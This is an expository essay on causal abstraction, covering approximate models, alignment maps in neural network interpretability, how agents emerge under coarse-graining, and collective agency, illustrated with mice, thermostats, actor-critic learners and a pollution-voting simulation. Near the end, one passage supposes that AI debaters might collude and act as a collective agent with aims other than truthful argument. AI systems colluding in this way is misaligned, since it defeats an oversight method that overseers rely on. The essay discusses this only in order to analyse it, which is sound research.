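| Uniform transformation | For any probabilities of the low-level background conditions, there are high-level ones that make the routes agree |
| Abstraction | In addition, the value map reaches every high-level state and determines the intervention map |
| Strong abstraction | In addition, the high-level model allows every intervention on its variables, and the routes agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation |
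| Constructive abstraction | In addition, each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables |

The requirements for an exact transformation are weak enough that two unrelated models can meet them. A model of an election can be an exact transformation of a model of the tides if we allow no interventions in either, choose background conditions that make one particular tide and one particular election result certain, and use a value map that turns every tide into that election result. Mapping the tide model's outcome then gives the same result as running the election model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a less extreme case in which a high-level model remains an exact transformation after one of its causal relationships is removed.

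Uniform transformations prevent a modeller from hiding a mismatch by choosing convenient probabilities. If everyone's HDL is 1, the model D = T works for diets that change LDL. But the transformation to this model isn't uniform, because the model fails in a population where some people's HDL is 2.

But the modeller can still choose a strange intervention map. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and in another the switch and the lamp are causally unrelated. The first model allows only interventions that set the switch, and the second allows only interventions that set the switch and the lamp to the same position. If we translate "turn on the switch" as "turn on the switch and the lamp", the two models always give the same results and each is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch affects the lamp only in the first model.

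Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving the intervention map from the value map. They apply the value map to every low-level state in which the intervened variables have their new values, then check whether the results are exactly the high-level states that some high-level intervention allows. The value map for the switch and the lamp leaves every state as it is, so "turn on the switch" can only be translated as itself. In the cholesterol example, setting L to 2 and H to 1 fixes the balance at 1, so it corresponds to "set B to 1". Setting only L to 2 leaves the balance at 0, 1 or 2, depending on HDL, and doesn't correspond to any high-level intervention. In a similar example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters are split into three groups and the high-level model has only each group's total vote, so changing one person's vote has no translation. The requirement that the value map reach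 every high-level state also excludes the tides and the election, since that map reaches only one election result.

An abstraction may still have variables that can't be set independently. Suppose a picture has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and a high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap in 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black. Because one count restricts the other, the model is an abstraction but not a strong one.

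Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples fails for a different reason. The low-level model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass still allows any pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so the derived intervention map translates this change as "do nothing". But doubling the mass while velocity and height stay fixed doubles both energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, though it is an ordinary abstraction if the modeller allows only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

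The balance model is a constructive abstraction, because B summarises L and H while D stands for itself. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice. They conjecture, but don't prove, that strong abstractions are always constructive, subject to minor technical conditions. The review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes how other researchers have used category theory to define abstraction. One of these definitions starts with a map between the two causal graphs instead of a map between their states.

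All these definitions keep the two levels in separate models. If we put LDL, HDL and total cholesterol in one ordinary causal model, we would have to consider changing the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed, which is impossible. Beckers and Halpern think it could still be useful to treat a low-level event as a cause of a high-level one, but leave this for future work. *Factored space models* (2024) also addresses causality between levels of abstraction.

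### When the match is only approximate

The ideal gas law is very useful, though it is not exactly true of any real gas. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and they propose a way to measure how inaccurate a given model is. For each low-level intervention and background condition, there are two ways to compute the high-level state. One is to run the low-level model and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention and background condition first, then run the high-level model. The model's error is the largest distance between the two results over all allowed interventions and background conditions, using the best translation of the background conditions. A model with zero error is an exact abstraction.

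In the cholesterol example, a total of 2 can occur with a risk of 4 or a risk of 0, so any model based on the total has a worst-case error of at least 2. A model that ignores the total and always predicts a risk of 2 has a worst-case error as low as any of theirs.

One example is the climate pattern El Niño. Chalupka and colleagues started with wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of places in the equatorial Pacific. They replaced each set of measurements with a single variable that had far fewer possible values, while trying to preserve the effect of wind on temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to what climate scientists call El Niño. The model's predictions were informative but not exact, because winds assigned the same value did not always have exactly the same effect.

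The worst case can be too strict a standard. Someone could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an error that weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. For each intervention, they average the error over these ways and over the background conditions, then take the highest average.

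Suppose doctors set total cholesterol only to 1, 2 or 3, with HDL at 1 nine times out of ten. The model D = T is right in those cases and off by 2 in the rest, so its average error is 0.2, although its worst-case error is still 2. But this average depends on what doctors usually do. If they switched to diets that raise HDL, the model would become much less accurate without any change in how cholesterol affects the heart.

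The error also depends on what the modeller cares about. If a model predicts people's height and gender, a researcher who is only interested in gender can give height zero weight when measuring distance. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open, so calling a model approximately faithful means little unless that measure is specified.

### Whether every system fits every model

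The definitions so far let the modeller choose the value map, and a modeller with enough freedom can map almost anything onto almost anything else. Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning in *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them.

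Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock for four seconds. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because its surroundings keep affecting it slightly. We can label its states in the four seconds s1, s2, s3 and s4. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. We could do the same for any other sequence, including the steps of a long calculation.

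David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it goes through the right sequence of states and, had it been in a different state, would have moved to whatever state the automaton's rule requires. Putnam's definitions don't guarantee what the rock would have done if someone had kicked it after two seconds. In the terms used here, Putnam's map is guaranteed to make the two routes agree only when nobody intervenes and the background conditions are the actual ones.

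Chalmers found that this requirement alone doesn't solve the problem, at least for automata without inputs. If an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that can point to different numbers, we can define its states so that it would also have made the right transitions from other starting states. He therefore turned to automata whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. This resembles the requirement for a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.

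Researchers who study neural networks often relax that requirement, because a single neuron may carry information about several things at once. They apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to each layer's outputs, then divide the results into groups and treat each group as one variable of a simple algorithm. To test the match, they run the network on one input, replace one group's values with those it has on another input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

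Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, this test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
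- Every layer can take values that lead to any of the possible outputs.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a complex enough alignment map can compute what the algorithm would do and set the layer's values to produce the right output. Researchers then credit the network with computation that the map performs. The theorem covers only interventions that use values the network could reach from some input, possibly after other such interventions. This condition is weaker than strong abstraction, but researchers typically use it.

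Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex alignment map, the algorithm matched language models almost perfectly, even untrained ones with random weights. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

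This is a problem for both Chalmers's first reply and research on neural networks. The untrained models passed a test that involves interventions, so they had the right counterfactual structure under the chosen map, at least for the cases tested. Whether that structure belongs to the network or to the map depends on which maps we permit.

### Restrictions on the maps

The strictest option gives each high-level variable its own neurons. Some individual neurons carry meaningful information, which supports this restriction, but many others respond to several unrelated concepts.

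A common alternative is to permit only linear alignment maps, which form weighted sums of the neurons' values. Many studies have located concepts in networks this way. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a complex map's accuracy was almost perfect from the start of training. This suggests that the linear map was picking up something the model had learned. But there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear restriction intuitive here but cannot justify it formally.

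One could also penalise complex maps. Researchers faced the same issue with probes (small models trained to read information from a network), since a powerful probe may memorise the answers. They proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on one.

The most convincing test of a map is whether it works on cases that weren't used to build it. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it did badly. Putnam's map fails even sooner, because it assigns no state to the rock's fifth second. By contrast, the rule for calculating a gas's temperature works on a new container of gas without adjustment. The test isn't decisive, since some of the complex maps did work on new examples that resembled the old ones. How different the new cases have to be is still a matter of judgement.

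Even a good value map does not determine which real-world actions count as interventions in the model. Someone who believes that total cholesterol always increases risk could dismiss every experiment with HDL by saying those diets changed something besides the total. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia claims that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, A stays the same, and she concludes that she was right.

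Sofia's prediction could not have failed, even if B caused A, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves A's distribution unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the data from before any intervention also passes every experiment. They also show that only a circular interpretation can meet all of several natural requirements on how to match actions with interventions, so experiments can refute a model only if we drop at least one of those requirements.

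In practice, experimental protocols and background knowledge often limit what counts as an intervention. If researchers specify in advance that any diet raising total cholesterol by a given amount counts as setting the total, they can discover that their model is wrong, as happened with the conflicting studies.

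## How an agent can appear in a model whose parts are not agents

The mechanised model of the mouse has an arrow from M_U, which represents where the cheese usually is, to M_D, the mouse's decision rule, but doesn't explain what makes the rule respond. At the level of particles, each responds only to the forces on it at that moment, not to where the cheese usually is. In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) called this the reductive agency problem: how can parts that are not agents make up an agent?

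### Responding to a model instead of a value

In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow means that one variable responds to the value of another. To be an agent, a mouse has to respond to how getting the cheese (U) depends on which way it goes (D). No single variable in the graph has that dependence as its value, so adding arrows to the graph of a mouse that always heads right doesn't make the mouse an agent. An arrow into D from the cheese's location today would let the mouse smell the cheese, but it would still follow a fixed rule. An arrow from U to D would create a loop, because the mouse's choice would depend on whether that same choice gets it the cheese.

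Wentworth draws the model that an agent responds to as a cloud with a small graph inside it. For the mouse, the cloud would contain D → X → U, and an arrow would run from the cloud to D. The graph inside has no loop because D responds to the model, not to the later values of X and U. D changes if somebody changes the model, but otherwise the mouse behaves exactly like one that always heads right.

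Wentworth thinks that adding arrows to an ordinary graph can't turn it into this kind of diagram, because a cloud is a different type of thing from a variable. But he suggests that an ordinary graph might become such a diagram when coarse-grained. For this to work, some ordinary intervention in the low-level graph must have the same effect as changing the model inside the cloud at the high level.

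### The outlier detector

Wentworth's example consists of a hidden quantity, several independent measurements of it, and a detector that reports whether any measurement is an outlier. In a version with invented numbers, a room is at 20 degrees and five thermometers each measure its temperature to within 0.1 degrees. A lamp lights if any reading is more than 1.5 degrees from the median. In the low-level graph, an arrow runs from the room's temperature to each thermometer and from each thermometer to the lamp.

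If nobody interferes, the readings all lie between 19.9 and 20.1 and the lamp stays off. It would also stay off if the room warmed to 30 degrees, since the readings would rise together. If somebody instead jams the third thermometer at 25, the median is still about 20, the third reading is about 5 degrees above it, and the lamp lights. This is a hard intervention, so it removes the arrow from the room to that thermometer.

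We could therefore say that the lamp lights when an arrow from the room to a thermometer is missing. In this coarser description, the lamp responds to the structure of a causal model, although every arrow in the low-level graph carries an ordinary temperature reading.

The coarser description is only approximately faithful. If somebody jams the third thermometer at 20, the arrow is missing but the lamp stays off. If they jam it at a random whole number from 0 to 40, three of the 41 possible values (19, 20 and 21), or about 7%, fail to light the lamp. The lamp also stays off if somebody jams all five thermometers at 25, because the readings still agree.

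Wentworth doesn't regard the detector as a full agent, because no arrow runs from the cloud back to something inside the cloud. The lamp responds to the thermometers, but it isn't part of the model it responds to. Connecting the lamp to an alarm that summons a repairer wouldn't make the detector a full agent. If somebody then cut the wire to the alarm, the lamp would light in the same cases as before, so its rule, unlike the mouse's, doesn't depend on what it achieves.

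### A mouse that learns from earlier trials

The lamp can respond to a missing arrow because it has five readings to compare. A mouse can use its experience of several trials in a similar way. Another of Wentworth's posts, *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, lists many cases where the low-level model repeats the same component at each time step and the high-level model leaves out time and describes the long-run behaviour.

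One way an agent can appear is through feedback control, as in a thermostat. At the low level, the room's temperature affects the sensor, the sensor affects the heater, and the heater affects the later temperature. At the high level, the setting on the dial causes the long-run temperature. Opening a window cools the room at first, but a powerful enough heater brings the temperature back to the setting, so the high-level causal graph would have no arrow from the window to the long-run temperature.

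Kenton and colleagues remove time in this way in their slot-machine example, and the same steps work for the mouse. Suppose the mouse heads right in its first trial. If it gets the cheese, it keeps heading right in later trials, and otherwise it heads left in all of them. In the low-level graph, the mouse's first choice affects where it ends up, which affects whether it eats. Whether it eats determines its rule for the second trial, which determines its second choice. All the arrows run forward in time, and the rule depends on an ordinary event, whether the mouse ate in the first trial.

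We now leave the first trial's choice, position and meal out of the graph. The mouse gets the cheese in that trial with probability 0.70, so its rule for the second trial is "head right" with probability 0.70. If somebody had arranged for the cheese to be on the left 90% of the time, this probability would have been 0.30. Since the meal that carried this influence is no longer in the graph, an arrow has to run directly from the cheese's mechanism in the first trial to the mouse's rule in the second. An arrow also runs from the ice's mechanism to that rule, for the same reason.

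Merging the two trials' mechanisms, as in the slot-machine example, then gives the earlier graph, with arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D.

A mouse that learns from one trial is not a very good agent, since it settles on the wrong side 30% of the time. Suppose instead that it goes right for several trials and then keeps going right only if it ate in more than half of them.

| Trials before the mouse settles | Settles on the right if the cheese is usually there | Settles on the right if the cheese is usually on the left |
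|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A high-level model in which the mouse always makes the best choice is wrong 30% of the time in the first row and 0.1% of the time in the last. This agent-like model becomes more accurate as the number of trials increases, but there is no particular number at which the mouse becomes an agent.

The merged model's accuracy also depends on when somebody moves the cheese. Moving it before the first trial corresponds to setting M_U. If somebody moves it after the mouse has settled on a side, the merged model predicts that the mouse will switch, but this mouse will keep going to the old side because it has stopped learning. The merged model therefore describes the mouse together with its training, much as the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers.

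### Influence that seems to run backwards

The mouse eats after it chooses, but in the merged graph the arrow runs from the mechanism for eating to the mechanism for choosing. Kenton and colleagues point out that this closely matches Scott Garrabrant's definition of agency in *Saving Time* (2021), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His shortest definition is that "agency is time travel". An agent chooses its actions by modelling their future consequences, so in a sense the consequence causes the action.

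The mouse's rule comes from earlier trials, though, so later events don't influence earlier ones. If the rule settles after 51 trials, moving the cheese only in trial 52 affects whether the mouse eats in that trial, but not the choice it has already made. The influence seems to run backwards only because M_U stands for where the cheese usually is, both in the early trials and in trial 52. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* distinguishes interventions on one repeated component from interventions on all of them at once, and only the second kind makes the mouse's choice seem to depend on the future.

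Merging can also create loops. Suppose two drivers on a narrow road learn from their encounters which side to keep to. Each driver's rule depends on the other's, so the merged graph has arrows in both directions between the two rules. The unmerged graph has no loop, because each driver's rule today depends on what the other did yesterday. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among mechanisms but not among ordinary variables, and they interpret multiple solutions as multiple equilibria of a game. Here, the drivers might both keep left or both keep right. The merged graph doesn't determine which, because that depended on early encounters that the modeller left out.

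Garrabrant explains the apparent time travel without repeated trials. In his view, an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the choice comes before the actual consequences. This explanation also covers someone planning her first trip to a city, even though there are no earlier trials to merge.

Garrabrant wants to give a similar account of Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box that contains a little money. A predictor has already put a lot of money in the closed box if it predicted that she would leave the open one. He would like to say that an abstract model of her action comes before the predictor fills the boxes, although the action itself comes after.

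He argues that standard causal models handle this badly. A coarse variable is a function of more detailed variables, so the arrow should run from the detailed variables to the coarse one, but in his examples the coarse variable comes first. If we put it first in the model, we could also add a second copy computed from the detailed variables, and nothing would stop us from swapping the two copies. Beckers and Halpern avoid this problem by keeping the two levels in separate models, but then no arrow can run from a coarse consequence to a detailed action.

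I think this is less of a difficulty for the mouse than for Newcomb's problem. The mouse's expectation of cheese is a state of its brain, and it can be wrong. An experimenter could change the expectation through training without changing where the cheese will be in the next trial, so the expectation and the meal are separate variables. But in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is always right, nobody can change what the person will do without changing the prediction.

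### When a learned rule has settled

In his master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) set out general rules for removing time from a model of a learner. The original model has a copy of every variable at each time step. It also has update edges, which are arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms. In the mouse example, an update edge would run from a meal to the mouse's decision rule. Earlier researchers had assumed that ordinary variables don't influence mechanisms.

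Ånestrand allows an update edge only if the event directly affects the mechanism at every later step. If a smell affects only today's choice, the modeller should draw an ordinary arrow from the smell to the choice.

He then derives a temporally abstracted model, which describes the system after learning has finished. The model represents every outcome that the learning could settle into, provided that it meets three conditions:

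- The probabilities of the ordinary variables stay the same from one time step to the next.
- The learned rules no longer change.
- The ordinary variables depend on one another in the same way at every step.

The last condition needs an exception, because the model leaves out the past. Suppose a frost last night froze the floor and made the mouse hungry. In a model that starts this morning, the ice and the hunger would be correlated with no common cause in the model. Ånestrand adds a hidden variable to represent the missing cause.

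The world can change and still meet these conditions. Ånestrand considers a variable that cycles through three values. Suppose the cheese moved every day around three squares in a fixed cycle. The long-run probability of finding it in each square would stay at one third, so a mouse that couldn't keep track of the days would do best to act as if each square were equally likely.

Some dependencies in such a model are logical rather than causal. In one of Ånestrand's examples, a learner's previous action affects the situation it faces next, and in a special case the best action in each situation always leads back to that situation. The learner gets stuck in one of two situations and never finishes learning what to do in the other. Its rule determines which situation lasts, and the situation determines which part of the rule it learns, so Ånestrand draws arrows in both directions between the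 two. Someone could still force a different rule on the learner, but couldn't set the long-run probability of a situation to a value that the rest of the model rules out.

The requirement that rules stop changing excludes some learners that pass other tests. One example is a mouse that repeats its last choice if it got the cheese and switches if it didn't. When the cheese is on the right 70% of the time, a mouse that
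went right last time goes right again with probability 0.70. If it went left, it switches to right with probability 0.70, because that is the chance it missed the cheese. From the second trial onwards, it therefore goes right 70% of the time, or 30% of the time if the cheese is on the left 70% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues measure a rule by watching many trials, so they would find that this mouse's rule responds to where the cheese usually is. Under Ånestrand's conditions, however, each meal directly affects only the next choice, so it doesn't qualify for an update edge. The mouse has one fixed rule, "repeat what worked", and the last trial is an input to it. The same could be said of the robot that remembers its last twenty attempts.

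Ånestrand acknowledges that it is not always clear which variables should be mechanisms, and that the choice can change the number of agents. Suppose a system contains two learners. If we treat both learners' rules as mechanisms, we consider only outcomes in which both settle. If we treat the second learner's rule as an ordinary variable, we may find outcomes in which only the first learner settles, and the second is then part of the first's environment.

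A rule can settle without being an agent's rule. For example, a mouse might form a habit of going whichever way it happened to go first. Its rule would settle, but not because of what the rule achieved. Ånestrand therefore says that some temporally abstracted models don't represent agents.

He also calls these models "logical by nature", since they don't describe the system at any specific time, and he doubts that they represent anything in the physical universe. His doubt seems too strong to me. A town's average rainfall isn't a fact about any particular day either, but it depends on how much rain falls there, not on who calculates it.

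### Which models contain agents

These derivations show that coarse-graining a graph without agents can produce one with an agent, but they start with a learner and assume the modeller already knows how it learns. Kenton and colleagues work through only one example of merging and leave a general treatment for future work. They also warn that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether their procedure finds any agents.

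Ånestrand doesn't give a way to tell whether a learned rule will settle, and he leaves open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for a system to have the stable probabilities he requires. People may never meet those conditions exactly, because their memories keep growing. He expects the models to remain useful when things change slowly, but he doesn't prove how slow the change must be.

Wentworth asked for a more general theory of which models without agents coarse-grain into which models with agents, and which questions about the agents we can then answer using the low-level model. One theorem rules out high-level agents under certain conditions, but it doesn't identify the cases where agents do appear. Someone who started with a list of a mouse's particles, without knowing they formed a mouse, would still need a way to decide which variables to merge.

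## When several agents count as one

Unlike the particles of a mouse, the members of a group are often agents themselves. A newspaper may report that one country wants a treaty and another opposes it, and readers can use this to predict what the countries will do without knowing anything about individual citizens. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when describing a group as an agent is justified. In their view, several agents count as one collective agent if a causal model that replaces them with a single agent is faithful to the detailed model.

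The group doesn't need a leader or even a common aim. The paper's examples include a jazz band improvising, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a market of buyers and sellers. The work grew out of a worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone.

### Agents relative to a goal and a standard of rationality

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a mechanised causal model and define an agent relative to two things the modeller supplies. One is a utility function, which assigns a number to every combination of values of the ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues had made utility a variable in the graph, but this causes a problem when two agents have opposite preferences about the same thing. If one person wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utility variables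 would be linked logically rather than causally, so nobody could intervene on one without changing the other.

The modeller also supplies a rationality relation. For each setting of all the other mechanisms, the relation lists the decision rules that a rational agent with the given utility function might use. A variable is an agent, relative to that relation and utility function, if its actual rule is on the list in every setting.

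They mostly use the best-response relation, which lists the rules with the highest expected utility. For example, if the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, the mouse's list includes both "head right" and "head left". A more lenient relation could also list rules whose expected utility is within some margin of the highest.

If a modeller can pick any utility function, anything can be an agent, because every rule is a best response for something indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently, given the same values of its direct causes, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock in the pipe does not meet this definition, because its width stays the same whatever happens to the pipe.

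This condition excludes variables whose behaviour never changes, but it allows utility functions that rank all outcomes equally. A variable whose rule changes arbitrarily is still a non-trivial agent relative to such a function. The label is informative only if the utility function favours some outcomes over others.

### Replacing a group with one agent

To compare a group with a single agent, the modeller gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables. These sets can't overlap, but they can leave some low-level variables out. A value map τ computes each high-level variable from its set, and an intervention map ω translates settings of the low-level mechanisms into settings of the high-level ones. Some low-level settings may have no translation. The high-level model is a mechanised abstraction if, for every low-level intervention m that does have one,

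τ(P_L[m]) = P_H[ω(m)]

The equation has the same form as Rubenstein and colleagues' consistency condition, but here the interventions set mechanisms, and the remaining mechanisms may respond. If somebody scatters grit on the ice, the mouse may adopt a new rule, and both sides of the equation describe what happens after it does. When the responses can settle in more than one way, as with the two drivers on the narrow road, each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be identical. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes.

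In a strong mechanised abstraction, every possible setting of every high-level mechanism corresponds to some low-level intervention. Without this requirement, the high-level model could describe how an agent would respond to situations that nobody could bring about.

A group can fail to meet the basic condition even if its members want exactly the same thing. Suppose two friends choose separately whether to go to the park or the museum. Each gets a utility of 2 if they meet at the museum, 1 if they meet at the park and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the park, going there is a best response for both. Meeting at either place is therefore a stable outcome in the low-level model, but a single agent choosing for both would always pick the museum. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that two best responders with a shared utility need not form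 a collective best responder.

The friends would form a single agent if each picked the best place assuming the other would adapt to that choice. Both would then go to the museum, and the single-agent model would be faithful as long as they broke ties the same way. Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns all decisions with a shared utility to one agent, so it treats the friends as one agent however they reason.

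### The actor and the critic

Two agents with different goals can also form a collective agent. Many reinforcement learning programs have a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)² for the action the actor took, so it does best when its prediction is accurate. Neither part has reward as its utility. The critic does perfectly well if it correctly predicts no reward, and the actor does well whenever the prediction is high, even if the prediction is wrong.

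In an example with invented numbers, such a program controls a robot that can push a door or wait. The door ends up open 70% of the time if the robot pushes and 20% if it waits. At first the robot receives a reward 90% of the time when the door is open and 10% when it is shut. An experimenter then swaps the two reward rates.

| | Reward mostly when the door is open | Reward mostly when the door is shut |
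|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for pushing | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Expected reward for waiting | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Action the actor takes, with an accurate critic | Push | Wait |

The actor switches only because the critic's predictions have changed. If the experimenter froze the predictions at 0.66 and 0.26 before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep pushing.

Kenton and colleagues had already discussed this kind of system, and their procedure finds two agents in it, with separate utilities. But a standard method for finding incentives in single-agent diagrams then suggests that neither agent has any reason to influence the state, which here is whether the door is open. This seems wrong, since the program as a whole opens or shuts the door to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram, with the action, the state and the reward but no critic, is also accurate. In that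 diagram, one agent influences the state to get the reward. However, they gave no argument for why the coarser diagram is accurate.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarser model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed model in a case with two actions, two states and a reward that either arrives or doesn't. The maps leave the action, state and reward as they are and drop the critic. If someone changes how the action affects the state, or how the state affects the reward, the critic's predictions move to the new expected rewards and the actor picks the action with the larger one. A single agent trying to maximise reward would take the same action. The high-level decision is therefore a best responder whose utility is the reward, although no low-level agent has that utility.

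The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take, but the critic's utility alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that after the swap the critic predicts 0.34 for pushing, which is correct, and 0.20 for waiting, which is far too low. The actor pushes, so the error about waiting is never discovered. Neither the actor nor the critic could do better by changing only its own rule, yet the robot gets an expected reward of 0.34 when it could have had 0.74. The two are best responders, but together they don't form a reward-maximising agent. This is why real programs usually try some actions at random.

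The collective agent also exists only for some interventions. The coarser model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent tampering with the critic's predictions or predict what the robot would do as a result.

### A theorem that rules agents out

Besides showing that a particular agent is present, one might want to show that no agent can appear when a model is coarse-grained. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. In a strong mechanised abstraction, a high-level variable is not a non-trivial agent if

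- the low-level variables behind it have independent mechanisms, meaning that their rules stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and
- the value map for its direct causes loses no information, so that one could recover the low-level values from the high-level ones.

The proof compares any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level intervention produces each setting. The low-level rules are the same in both cases, so the low-level variables respond to their causes in the same way. The high-level causes carry all the information in the low-level causes, so the high-level variable also responds to its causes in the same way. It therefore cannot be a non-trivial agent, because a non-trivial agent's response must differ between some settings.

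To see why the map must not lose information, consider a mouse with an inborn reflex to freeze whenever it hears an owl and at no other time. Suppose that no night has both an owl and thunder, and that a high-level model records only whether there was a loud noise.

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with thunder | 30% | 5% |
| Nights with an owl | 10% | 15% |
| Nights with a loud noise | 40% | 20% |
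| How often the mouse freezes when it hears an owl | 100% | 100% |
| How often it freezes when there is a loud noise | 25% | 75% |

The reflex is the same all year, but a model that doesn't distinguish owls from thunder can match these numbers only if the mouse's rule changes with the season. In that model, the mouse seems to have learned that loud noises are more dangerous in winter. The abstraction can even be strong, provided someone could also train the mouse to freeze at a quarter, or three quarters, of all loud noises.

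Despite this apparent change of rule, the mouse isn't a best responder to any non-trivial goal. In the high-level model, its utility can depend only on whether there is a loud noise and whether it freezes. If freezing at a loud noise is better than not freezing, the mouse should freeze as often as it can in both seasons, and if it is worse, as rarely as it can. The mouse could rationally switch between 25% and 75% only if it were indifferent. The theorem gives conditions under which behaviour can't change, and its proof doesn't assume rationality. When those conditions fail, we know only that the behaviour might change, and we still have to check whether the changes serve a goal.

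The proof also assumes that the high-level model includes every low-level cause of the decision, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If the model omits a cause entirely, a shift in that cause can look like a change in the decision's rule, as the shift from thunder to owls did.

The theorem helps explain how a mouse made of particles could be an agent. If the laws that govern the particles never change, the mouse's low-level mechanisms are independent. A faithful high-level model in which the mouse changes its rule must then either lose or omit something about the causes of its choice, or include settings that nobody could produce. For the mouse that learns where the cheese is, the causes that the merged model omits are the earlier trials. But this mouse, unlike the reflex, gets more cheese by changing its rule.

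Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such theorems could help with AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. The method could fail if the debaters colluded and so became a collective agent with some aim other than making truthful arguments. This particular theorem would be difficult to apply because a debater may respond to any detail of a long exchange. A summary would have to keep all of those details, so it would hardly simplify the exchange.

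### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each, to see how well a model with one agent per country predicts the results of votes on pollution. They describe this as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is pollution in the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The citizen benefits from local pollution up to a point, and total pollution harms everyone. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's.

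The high-level model replaces each country's citizens with one agent. The country's utility has the same form, with numbers A, B and D, and its best response to the world total is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The prediction depends only on two ratios: A/B, roughly the country's appetite for pollution, and D/B, its sensitivity to the world total. One observed outcome can't determine both, so the researchers assumed that the interventions change only the appetite, which is provably true for one of their three voting systems. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into each country's appetite, and tested it on 500 more.

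The voting systems are:

- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, in which citizens report their utility functions, payments make honesty the best policy, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility.
- Median voting, in which the country adopts the median citizen's vote.
- Random dictator, in which one citizen, picked at random in each country, decides.

The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

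| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

If every citizen had parameters in the middle of the simulated ranges, total pollution would be about 8.3. The model's error is under 1% of that total for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting and about 2% for median voting.

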